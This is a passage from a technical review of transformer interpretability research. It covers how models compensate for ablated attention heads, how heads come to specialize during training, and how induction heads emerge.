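$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

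If the logit is 15, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2 percent change in scale has offset more than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has replaced its function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100 percent to get this figure, and they treat it as a rough indication.

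MLP neurons account for another part of the compensation. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting $0.7x$. Together they add $0.3x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure". In Llama-7B, they ablated one late head and looked at the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer. In more than 40 percent of cases, a single neuron offset at least a tenth of the head's direct effect.

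They give no overall share for MLP neurons. Many other neurons change slightly in both directions, and these changes largely cancel, so any total depends on how one counts. The neurons that repair most also vary with the text. When one head in Pythia-160M was removed, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16 percent of tokens.

Self-repair may also be weaker for the heads that best support the specialist view. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that the model doesn't seem to compensate for the removal of previous-token and induction heads.

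### A head that suppresses repetition

Head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, shows how repair can be a side effect of what a head ordinarily does. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines the head's behavior on web text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it has already appeared. The head's query reflects this prediction and matches the key of the earlier "love", so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

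The weights support this account. For 85 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. McDougall and colleagues also deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and this preserved 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions. Few heads have been described as thoroughly on ordinary text, so 10.7 is a strong example of a specialized head, although it seems only to hurt performance on the names task.

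Head 10.7 also repairs the names task, without a mechanism dedicated to repair. Normally the name movers predict "Mary", so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. When the name movers are removed, there is little prediction to suppress, so 10.7 stops lowering the score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads.

The backup heads respond in the opposite way. They attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and they attend to it more and raise its score when the name movers are removed. The trigger for this change is less clear. McDougall and colleagues removed from the backups' queries the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts the correct name, and most of the backups hardly changed.

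### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works more like head 10.7 than like a backup. In their view, a component that seems to compensate for an ablated one was already responding to it, and ablation only reveals the response. A single removal can't test this, because a component that switches on only when another is removed and one that always responds in proportion to its input could produce the same before and after measurements. So they changed the signal gradually.

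They used pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let $a$ be the activation of the component they disturb (the "core") on one prompt, and $a'$ its activation on the other. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the core to a value $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the core keeps its normal value. At 0 it sits at the midpoint and no longer distinguishes the two answers, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite prompt. For a later component $r$, the proposed law is

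$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $E_r$ is how much $r$ supports the correct answer. To measure it, Ahmad and colleagues replace the activation of $r$ with its value on the opposite prompt and see how much of the margin disappears. The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the core, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the response to the core. They call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

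Suppose the core adds 2 to the margin at full dose and nothing at dose 0, and the rest of the model adds 1 in both cases. A later head has $\text{own} = 0$ and $\gamma = -0.8$, so it contributes −0.8 at full dose and 0 at dose 0. The margin is then 2 − 0.8 + 1 = 2.2 in the intact model and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.0 at dose 0. The core's contribution falls by 2.0 but the margin falls by only 1.2, so the formula for self-repair gives 0.8, which matches the rise in the later head's contribution. The later head appears to compensate for the ablation, but it has only stopped lowering the correct answer's margin.

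One neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it behaves much like this. On true statements, its fitted line gives −1.06 at the normal dose, −0.33 at dose 0 and +0.40 with the signal reversed.

Across four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, 68 of 81 later components followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. These results provide little evidence about attention heads. The cores and 49 of the 68 components were MLP neurons. Another 18 were parts of a head's output, and none of the 68 was a whole head. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their only task was to judge a statement true or false. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the components because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

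"Followed the law" is a fairly weak claim here too, because a component passed if its slope reliably differed from zero, even if a straight line fitted poorly. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance at two intermediate doses held out from the fit, but a curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error at those held-out doses. The response is therefore smooth, which is evidence against a sudden switch, but it is not exactly linear and flattens out beyond full reversal.

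The test on GPT-2 small is smaller but more relevant, because it uses whole heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law under a test that also required a roughly linear response. All seven had negative slopes, and head 10.7's slope of −0.89 was seven times the next largest in magnitude. All ten heads passed under a second definition of the reference point.

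This explains head 10.7 well and the backups much less well. Only four of the seven heads are among the eight backups that Wang and colleagues listed. Two of the other backups, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes indistinguishable from zero. The remaining two backups are in the same layer as the disturbed name movers, so they could not respond. Wang and colleagues had found four backups that closely resemble name movers, but only one of them, 10.10, passed, with a slope of just −0.02.

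A negative slope also does not establish opposition. A head with $\text{own} = 0.8$ and $\gamma = -0.8$ fits the law perfectly, but it contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.8 at dose 0, as a backup should. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out "genuine gating", in which a component is uncoupled from the core in the intact model and activates only under ablation.

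*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that opposition is common in intact models. In the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, the outputs that adjacent layers write to the residual stream tend to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction.

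This makes standing opposition more plausible in the four larger models that Ahmad and colleagues tested. But the pattern involves whole layers, including MLPs as well as heads, and it does not appear in GPT-2, where researchers found the backup name movers.

### Three replacements for the same head

The dose depends on what replaces the core's output. Suppose the core has an activation of 3 on a prompt and 1 on its opposite, so that $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$. The last column gives the law's prediction for the later head when $\text{own} = 0$ and $\gamma = -0.8$.

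| Replacement | Value | Dose | Later head's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | +1 | −0.8 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +1.6 |
| Mean over both prompts | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, same answer | 3 | +1 | −0.8 |
| Resample, opposite answer | 1 | −1 | +0.8 |

Zero ablation overshoots and makes the later head appear to strongly support the correct answer, though in practice the response would level off before reaching +1.6. Resampling gives the same average as mean ablation, but half of the draws leave the signal unchanged and the other half reverse it.

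Mean ablation is not always neutral for a particular prompt either. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the dose it gives to the two name movers. The median dose was close to 0 for both, but the dose fell outside the range where the law applies (−1 to 1) for 40 percent of prompt pairs with head 9.6 and 8 percent with head 9.9. They suggest that uncontrolled doses explain some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair. That is plausible but hard to check on ordinary text, where most sentences have no natural opposite.

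Rushing and Nanda compared the three replacements on one head in Pythia-160M. On the tokens where the head had its largest direct effect, removing it usually reduced the LayerNorm scale, which magnified the remaining logits. This happened 91 percent of the time with resampling, 99 percent with means and 100 percent with zeros. They also examined a last-layer head whose removal only LayerNorm could compensate for. Zeroing this head sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been supporting that token. They recommend either holding the LayerNorm scale fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

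### Telling a backup from a standing opponent

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared single and joint removals on the names task. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Removing the name movers while freezing the backups at their earlier outputs, so that the backups could not respond, lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

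Both results show that these heads matter for the repair, but a standing opponent could also produce both results. The table below compares the opponent from the earlier example with a backup that contributes nothing while the core is working and 0.8 once the core is removed. The rest of the model adds 1 in the opponent's case and 0.2 in the backup's case, so both start from the same margin.

| Intervention | Margin with an opponent | Margin with a backup |
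|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Remove the core | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Remove the core and freeze the later head | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Remove only the later head | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Remove both | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Freezing gives 0.2 in both cases. It prevents the backup from compensating, but it also keeps the opponent subtracting 0.8 when there is nothing left to oppose. Joint removal also does more damage in both cases than the separate removals combined. With the opponent, the separate effects are a loss of 1.2 and a gain of 0.8, a net loss of 0.4, and the joint loss is 1.2. With the backup, the separate effects sum to a loss of 1.2, and the joint loss is 2.0.

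Removing the later head itself distinguishes the two cases. Removing the opponent improves the margin in the intact model but has no effect once the core is gone. Removing the backup has no effect unless the core is already gone, in which case it lowers the margin.

Gong and colleagues' search method uses this kind of difference. It ranks each head by how much the size of its ablation effect grows after the name movers are removed. In the example, the opponent's effect shrinks from 0.8 to 0 and the backup's grows from 0 to 0.8. A randomly chosen documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40 percent, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

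The direct contributions also suggest that the backups are not mainly opponents. Together they added 0.57 to the correct name's margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. These are group totals, so one or two of the backups could still be opponents.

A third possibility is that the backup heads may be name movers in later layers that do less when an earlier head has already moved the name. Rushing and Nanda observed that the backups sometimes move names on ordinary text, so they are not completely dormant. On the names task, the backups also began to move names when the researchers fed them the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

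The evidence for backup heads is much weaker outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues ran 12 further tests in GPT-2 small, covering four kinds of heads, to see whether their score predicted how much repair each head did. The correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, adding induction heads chosen by their method completed a circuit better than adding random heads. This shows that the method finds useful heads, but not that those heads were backups.

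A stronger test would combine the two approaches on whole heads in a larger model. Researchers would weaken the core by different amounts, record at each level whether each later head supports or opposes the correct answer, and then remove that head both with the core intact and with the core gone. An opponent's contribution to the correct answer would start below zero and rise toward zero as the core weakens. The contribution of a later copy of the core would start at or above zero and rise steadily, while that of an emergency backup would stay near zero until most of the signal had disappeared.

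## Why heads that start alike become different

The heads in a layer start with the same architecture and no assigned role, but during training a head can specialize, or come to duplicate, back up or counteract another head. Theorists have worked out how these differences can arise, mostly in models small enough to solve mathematically.

### Two heads and two patterns

Suppose two heads in the same layer start with identical weights, $\theta_1 = \theta_2$. The layer adds their outputs, so the loss $L$ depends on the heads only through the sum $o = f(\theta_1) + f(\theta_2)$. The gradient for head $h$ is

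$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_h} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o}\,\frac{\partial f(\theta_h)}{\partial \theta_h}$$

The first factor is the same for both heads, and so is the second, because their weights are equal. Each training step therefore changes both heads in the same way, so they stay identical. The random order of the training text does not separate them, since both heads process the same text. In practice, heads differ because their starting weights are chosen at random.

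Random starting weights differ only slightly in what they make a head do, so training also has to amplify the difference. Suppose a model should match closing brackets to opening brackets and closing quotation marks to opening quotation marks. Head $h$ has strength $a_h$ for brackets and $b_h$ for quotation marks, in both its queries and its keys. It then adds $a_h^2$ to the score between two brackets, $b_h^2$ to the score between two quotation marks, and $a_h b_h$ to the mistaken score between a bracket and a quotation mark. To keep the algebra short, there is no softmax, and the scores of the two heads simply add up. The totals should be 1, 1 and 0, so the errors are

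$$e_A = 1 - \sum_h a_h^2, \qquad e_B = 1 - \sum_h b_h^2, \qquad e_{AB} = -\sum_h a_h b_h$$

With the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{4}(e_A^2 + e_B^2 + 2e_{AB}^2)$, gradient descent in very small steps gives

$$\frac{da_h}{dt} = e_A a_h + e_{AB} b_h, \qquad \frac{db_h}{dt} = e_B b_h + e_{AB} a_h$$

If both heads start at (0.1, 0.1), they grow to (0.5, 0.5) and stop. All three totals are then 0.5, so the model matches a closing bracket to a quotation mark as strongly as to another bracket, and the loss stays at 0.25. A small initial difference changes the outcome:

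| Time | Head 1 (brackets, quotation marks) | Head 2 (brackets, quotation marks) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11, 0.09 | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.49, 0.34 | 0.34, 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.87, 0.13 | 0.13, 0.87 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.00 |

At first the heads mostly grow together. The gap $a_1 - a_2$ grows at the rate $e_A - e_{AB}$, which is close to 1 while the gap is small, so the gap grows about 2.7-fold per unit of time. A starting gap one tenth the size would delay the separation by 2.3 units but not prevent it.

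The heads in this example must become different, but they don't have to take one pattern each. Strengths of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) also give totals of 1, 1 and 0. Which solution training reaches depends on the starting weights.

### A solvable model with a softmax

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, found a similar sequence in a model that does use a softmax. Its input is a set of random vectors, each with $D$ entries. One vector also contains a signal, and the model has to output that vector. The direction of the signal changes from one input to the next, but it is always a combination of a few fixed hidden directions. Each of the $H$ heads has one trainable vector $k_h$, and the model averages their outputs:

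$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{softmax}(X k_h)^{\top} X$$

The rows of $X$ are the input vectors. If $k_h$ points along the signal, the vector that contains the signal tends to get the highest score.

In one version, the signal always contains the first hidden direction, while the second is added in half of the inputs and subtracted in the other half. All the heads first turn toward the first direction, since that helps on every input. They separate later, some aligning with the second direction and others with its opposite. In a simulation with two heads and $D = 10{,}000$, the first stage took about 1 unit of training time, and the heads began to separate at about 10 units.

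The delay occurs because the initial differences are tiny. A random vector with $D$ entries has an alignment of about $1/\sqrt{D}$ with any given direction, or 0.01 here. The alignment grows exponentially, as the gap did in the bracket example, so the time until the heads separate increases with $\log D$. By this rule, raising $D$ from 10,000 to 1 million makes the delay only about 1.5 times as long. Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that for very large $D$ the separation is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, occurring abruptly at a predictable time. Their simulations support this conjecture, but the researchers have not proved it.

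After the shared stage, the heads learn the remaining directions in decreasing order of signal variance, and learn directions of equal variance at the same time. Each new direction splits the heads again. With three directions, eight heads ended up at the eight possible combinations of plus and minus, so no head represented a single direction. If the early split is uneven, some heads later cross to the other side.

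### Why surplus heads can add noise

The heads in this model can't all be useful on every input. Suppose an input has four vectors, and head 1 puts nearly all its weight on the correct one. Head 2 has learned a different signal, so it spreads its weight evenly. The two heads' average weight is about 0.625 on the correct vector and 0.125 on each of the others. The sum of squared differences from the ideal weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 is then about 0.19, even though head 1 was right. More training cannot remove this error if other inputs need head 2, so surplus heads add lasting variance to the output.

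The cause is that softmax weights must sum to one. Sagitova and colleagues compare the ordinary softmax with softmax-1, which adds a term to the denominator:

$$a_{hj} = \frac{v\, e^{s_{hj}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_m e^{s_{hm}}}$$

Here $s_{hj}$ is the score that head $h$ gives vector $j$, $b_h$ is a learned constant for the head, and $v$ is a scale shared by all heads. Suppose $e^{b_h} = 96$ for both heads and $v = 2$. Head 1 gives the correct vector a score of 10 and the others 0, while head 2 gives all four a score of 0. Before scaling, head 1 still puts a weight of over 0.99 on the correct vector, but head 2 puts only 0.01 on each vector. After scaling, the combined weights are about 1.01 on the correct vector and 0.01 on each of the others, and the error drops from 0.19 to about 0.0003.

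A fixed multiplier for each head would not work as well, because a head may be needed for one input but not the next. Sagitova and colleagues prove that when the signal can point in opposite directions, neither plain softmax nor softmax with fixed multipliers can reach zero error, but softmax-1 can if the signal is strong enough.

They also introduce Bayes-softmax, which divides each head's exponentials by an average over all the heads, giving more weight to heads with high scores and less to uncertain ones. If the signal has a finite number of possible values and there is at least one head for each, Bayes-softmax can reach the lowest error possible for any method. It also makes the heads easier to interpret. On a task with images of handwritten digits, ordinary softmax heads each learned a blend of digits, while Bayes-softmax heads learned distinct ones. The way an architecture normalizes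 attention can therefore affect whether a head has one recognizable job.

The noise from surplus heads is probably a smaller problem in language models than in the solvable model. The solvable model has no value or output matrices, so each head must output whatever it attends to, whereas a head in a language model can contribute little by attending to an attention sink.

### One head at a time in in-context regression

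Surplus heads do no lasting harm in another solvable setting. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, trained models on sequences of pairs $(x_n, y_n)$, where $y_n = w^{\top} x_n$ and the weights $w$ are new in every sequence. At the end comes one more vector, $x_q$, and the model has to predict its $y$ from the earlier pairs. The model uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. In the simplest version, its prediction is

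$$\hat{y}_q = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\,(\beta^{\top} k_i)(q_i^{\top} x_q), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n$$

Each head has a key vector $k_i$, a query vector $q_i$ and a single number $v_i$ that sets how much it writes.

When the starting weights are small, the loss alternates between plateaus and abrupt drops. During each drop, one head's weights grow and its key and query align with a new principal direction of the $x$ vectors, starting with the direction of largest variance. In one experiment with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along four directions, the loss dropped four times. With very long sequences, the sizes of the drops would equal those variances. The time a head needs to learn a direction of variance $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, so the direction with variance 0.1 takes 16 times as long to learn as the one with variance 0.4.

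With long sequences and a suitable unit of time, the growing head follows

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2 - \lambda^3 v^5$$

The first term dominates while $v$ is small. A head at 0.02 then grows four times as fast as one at 0.01, so an early lead widens. The second term stops the growth at $v = \lambda^{-1/3}$, or about 1.36 for a variance of 0.4. Once some heads have covered every direction, no error remains to make the others grow, and they stay near zero. This is possible because a surplus head doesn't have to contribute to the output, whereas every head in the softmax model contributes a full share to the average. Sagitova and colleagues likewise contrast regression, where redundant components are asymptotically harmless, with their own model, where they add lasting variance.

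Each head learns a single direction in this experiment partly because its keys have only one dimension. Zhang and colleagues also tested heads whose keys have $R$ dimensions. Once such a head starts to grow, it quickly learns more directions, because its larger $v$ strengthens the gradients for all of its keys and queries. When there were eight directions to learn, they saw eight clear plateaus for $R = 1$, four for $R = 2$ and two for $R = 4$. Heads in language models have far more dimensions, so even under this theory a single head could learn many patterns at once.

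The separate stages also depend on small starting weights. Larger weights shorten the plateaus, and with the largest that Zhang and colleagues tried, the loss fell smoothly. They note that practical starting weights often fall between these two cases. When they added a softmax, the loss still fell in several steps, but they showed this only by simulation.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* that softmax heads can specialize when a model has to solve several regression tasks at once. In a slow warm-up phase, each head develops a preference for one task. The loss then falls rapidly as the heads settle on their tasks, and finally the weights converge. Each task goes to the head that the starting weights favored. The proof requires that there are at least as many heads as tasks and that the starting weights have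 a special structure.

This allocation is not guaranteed even for regression. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) found that softmax heads split into a positive and a negative group early in training and stay in those groups. With several tasks, some combinations of head and task counts led to superposition instead of a separate head for each task.

### A different optimizer can remove the stages

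These analyses assume plain gradient descent, but large networks are usually trained with Adam or, increasingly, a newer optimizer called Muon. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) applied a simplified version of Muon to the linear-attention model. The model then learned all its heads at the same time, rather than one by one as it did with gradient descent.

Muon rescales each update so that all its independent directions have the same size. If the gradient has size 4 for a strong pattern and 1 for a weak one, gradient descent moves four times as far toward the strong pattern. Muon moves equally far toward both, so the model can learn the weak pattern alongside the strong one.

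The choice of optimizer can affect what heads learn as well as when they learn it. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer softmax transformer with gradient descent and with Muon. The gradient descent version extrapolated to new but related data, while the Muon version did not. They suggest that when all heads learn at once, separate heads may learn related concepts instead of sharing one representation. This evidence comes from a small model, but DeepSeek-V4 was also trained with Muon, so an account in which heads emerge strictly one after another may not apply to it.

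### Why several small heads can beat one large head

Adler (2025) argues in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* that using one very wide head, instead of dividing the work among several heads, would waste capacity even if every token needs to attend to only one other token.

Suppose an attention layer has to store one target for each of $m$ tokens. The token vectors have $d$ dimensions, and $m$ is larger than $d$, so the vectors overlap. When a head looks up one token's target, it also picks up traces of the others it stores. For a head with $B$ targets and keys of width $d_k$, the correct match has a score proportional to $d_k$, while the interference is roughly

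$$\text{noise} \approx \frac{B}{d}\sqrt{d_k \log m}$$

Each head's width $d_k$ must therefore be at least proportional to $(B/d)^2 \log m$ to keep the noise below a fixed share of the correct score. A head with half as many targets needs only a quarter of the width, so twice as many such heads need only half the total width. The saving ends when the heads become too narrow, because even a head with few targets needs a width proportional to $\log m$ to tell tokens apart.

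The table applies this to 512 tokens with 64-dimensional vectors. Widths are in units of $\log m$, with constant factors left out.

| Heads | Targets per head | Width of each head | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 256 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | 128 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 64 | 1 | 8 |
| 16 | 32 | 1 | 16 |

The best number of heads in this example is $m/d = 8$. The calculation applies only to the way of storing targets that Adler analyzes, and a more efficient single-head design might need less width. A separate proof covers every design, but it gives only the minimum total width, which grows with the number of stored relations divided by $d$. With a softmax, the required width increases by another logarithmic factor, and using several heads still has an advantage, but a smaller one.

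Adler tested the prediction by training simplified attention layers on 64 to 512 tokens with vectors of 16 to 64 dimensions. These layers take the highest score from any head instead of using a softmax. The smallest total width that worked was close to $1.19\,m \log m / d$, a formula that explained 94 percent of the variance. The best number of heads rose roughly in proportion to $m/d$, and the best head widths were 5 to 24. A single head often failed at every width tried.

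A more realistic test used a complete one-layer transformer with GPT-2's token vectors held fixed. The model had to memorize a successor for each of 6,144 tokens and then find that successor's partner in the prompt. For example, if the successor of "dog" is "river" and the prompt pairs "river" with "lamp", the answer to "dog" is "lamp". The model needed information from only one position in the prompt, so attending to several positions gave no benefit.

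Models with several heads still did better than single-head models of the same total width, and they improved steadily as width increased. At widths of 256 and above, some single-head models collapsed to almost zero accuracy, while the others stalled near 81 percent. Eight heads were too many at a total width of 64, where each head had only 8 dimensions. The collapses suggest that one wide head is also harder to train, so interference may not explain the whole difference.

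According to the capacity argument, heads can lower the loss by becoming different, because two identical heads would store the same relations twice. Duplicates can still be useful, since Adler suggests that storing an important relation in several heads can average out the noise. Adler also suggests that many heads are prunable because models have more capacity than they use. Both ideas fit the pruning results, but researchers knew those results beforehand, and other explanations fit them too. A stronger test would vary the number of heads in full language models and measure interference between known relations.

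### What researchers have tested on natural text

Models trained on natural text provide some support for the prediction of a shared early stage. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the weights of an attention-only transformer early in training. If the starting weights are small, the layers become different only after they have all learned the same simple statistics, such as which token tends to follow another and which tokens occur in similar contexts.

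The formulas also predict the order of learning within each layer. After $s$ training steps, the output weights have grown roughly in proportion to $s$, the value weights to $s^2$, and the combined query-key weights to $s^4$. The model therefore starts to learn which tokens go together well before it learns where to attend. The trained weights closely matched the formulas, even somewhat beyond the early stage. However, the model has only one attention matrix per layer, so the experiment shows layers starting alike but does not directly test several heads in the same layer.

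The predicted order of learning is harder to test. To check whether heads in a language model learn the directions of highest variance first, researchers would need a list of the relevant patterns in natural text and a measure of how strong each one is. Sagitova and colleagues tested their predictions only on synthetic data and handwritten digits.

### Upper layers that specialize too early

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of specialization more directly in *Learning Less Is More*. They trained language models from scratch and found that upper layers can settle on sharp attention patterns too soon, while lower layers are still changing what they write to the residual stream. The upper layers therefore learn to match features that later move or disappear.

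The softmax makes such a mistake hard to undo because the gradient that could raise a token's score is proportional to the weight the token already has. If four tokens have equal weights, each has 0.25. If one has 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, the gradient for each of the others is multiplied by a weight 25 times smaller than in the equal case.

Zhu and colleagues reduced the learning rate of the query and key weights in the upper half of the layers to a quarter of normal. They restored it once heads in the lower half had begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token, usually about 4 percent of the way through training. In a 270-million-parameter model, this lowered the final perplexity from 26.80 to 26.30, averaged over three seeds, and the model needed 13 percent fewer tokens to reach the final loss of a normally trained model. In a 700-million-parameter model, perplexity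 fell from 18.23 to 18.10, and the model needed about 8 percent fewer tokens.

As intended, the change delayed sharp attention in the upper layers from 3 percent of training to 20 percent, while the lower layers kept their original schedule. The researchers also zeroed the upper queries and keys, which spreads attention evenly. At 3 percent of training, this raised perplexity by 82.3 in the ordinary model and by 0.35 in the slowed one. At the end of training, the increases were 146.1 and 17.4. The slowed model was better, even though it depended much less on where its upper heads attended.

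Halving the learning rate of every weight made the model much worse, with a perplexity of 31.42, so slower learning in general does not explain the gain. Sharp attention in the upper layers does not account for the problem on its own either. Penalizing it improved perplexity by only 0.06, while lowering the learning rate of just some weights improved it by 0.59 in the same comparison.

The benefit depended heavily on the rest of the architecture:

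| 270-million-parameter model | Reduction in perplexity from slower upper queries and keys |
|---|---|
| GPT-style | 0.59 |
| GPT-style with Llama's normalization | 0.52 |
| GPT-style without bias terms | 0.39 |
| GPT-style with a gated MLP | 0.11 |
| Llama-style | 0.02 |

A gated MLP multiplies two transformations of its input, so a feature must appear in both to have much effect. Early in training, the gated MLPs in the upper layers wrote less than half as much to the residual stream as ordinary MLPs did, so the upper heads had a smaller amount of unstable material to match. Each row comes from a single pair of runs, and the gain for the GPT-style model varied by about 0.08 between seeds, so the smallest gains may be noise. Llama and many other current models already use gated MLPs, so they would probably gain little from the slower learning rate.

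Zhu and colleagues call the problem premature specialization, but they measured how sharp the attention was and how much the model relied on the upper half as a whole. They did not identify what individual heads did, so the early heads may have had sharp attention without being specialized. The experiment is good evidence that the timing of attention learning affects a language model's final quality, at least in models of up to 700 million parameters without gated MLPs.

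## When specialized heads appear, duplicate and change during training

Induction heads give the clearest record of specialization in language models, because researchers can score every head at each saved checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues followed models of many sizes through training and found that induction heads formed in all those with more than one layer. The heads appeared early and almost all at once, usually between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which is 1 to 2 percent of the way through for the large models.

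### The induction transition

In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. Before the window, their loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats below their loss on the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, and stayed there for the rest of training. (A nat is a unit of loss. A gap of 0.4 nats means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.) The gap was similar across model sizes, except in one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads and never got much better at using earlier text.

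The change also leaves a visible bump in the loss curve. Most individual skills affect too few tokens to show up there, so the bump must reflect a widespread change. Olsson and colleagues checked which predictions had changed in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The models got better at completing "Dursleys", a token sequence that occurs several times. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". An induction head would cause both changes.

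The shared timing does not prove that induction heads cause all of the improvement. The researchers had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous. The models may also have learned to combine layers in general at this point, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. A constant gap of 0.4 nats between the losses on the 50th and 500th tokens can also hide later changes. The loss on the 50th token keeps falling during training, so the loss on the 500th must fall by the same amount to keep the gap constant, and new mechanisms may cause that drop.

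### Three parts that have to come together

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024, *What needs to go right for an induction head?*) trained small two-layer models without MLPs to find out why the transition is abrupt. Each model saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, and had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorizing them didn't help.

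Accuracy first stalled at 50 percent, when the model had learned to choose one of the two labels in its context but not how to tell which was correct. It then rose to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed. The researchers studied this jump with a method called clamping. From the start of training, they held part of the network's activity at the values a finished circuit would produce and let the rest learn normally.

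A simple example shows why several unfinished parts can cause a plateau. Suppose the output is the product $abc$, the target is 1 and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$. Gradient descent then gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

and similar equations for $b$ and $c$. If all three start at 0.1, $a$ grows at a rate of only 0.01, because $b$ and $c$ are small. The product takes about 8.1 units of time to grow from 0.001 to 0.125, and only 1.4 more to reach 0.73. If we clamp $b$ and $c$ at 1, $a$ starts growing at a rate of 0.9 and approaches its target smoothly, with no plateau.

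Singh and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a network with a single second-layer head:

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Only the first layer's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
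| Copying | First layer and matching | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth curve |
| First layer and matching | Copying | A smooth curve |

The abrupt change therefore seems to come from three parts that the model learns smoothly when the others are in place: the first layer's previous-token step, matching and copying. With more possible labels, copying took longer to learn and the transition came later, although researchers had often treated copying as the easy part. Increasing the number of characters also delayed the transition, by slowing down matching.

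Clamping shows that the parts depend on one another, but not which one emerges first. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies this mathematically in an even simpler model whose weights all start at zero. Three numbers describe the model's induction head: how strongly each label attends to the item before it, how strongly the final item attends to the label of a matching item, and how strongly the model outputs the label it attends to. The paper proves that these numbers emerge in a fixed order.

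The architecture determines the order in which the parameters start to change. While the output strength is zero, changing where the heads attend cannot affect the prediction, so only the output strength has a gradient. Matching can start to develop next because the first layer initially averages over all earlier positions, so its output already contains some information about the right item. Attention to the preceding item starts to develop last because it affects the output only through matching.

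### Why several heads learn the same job

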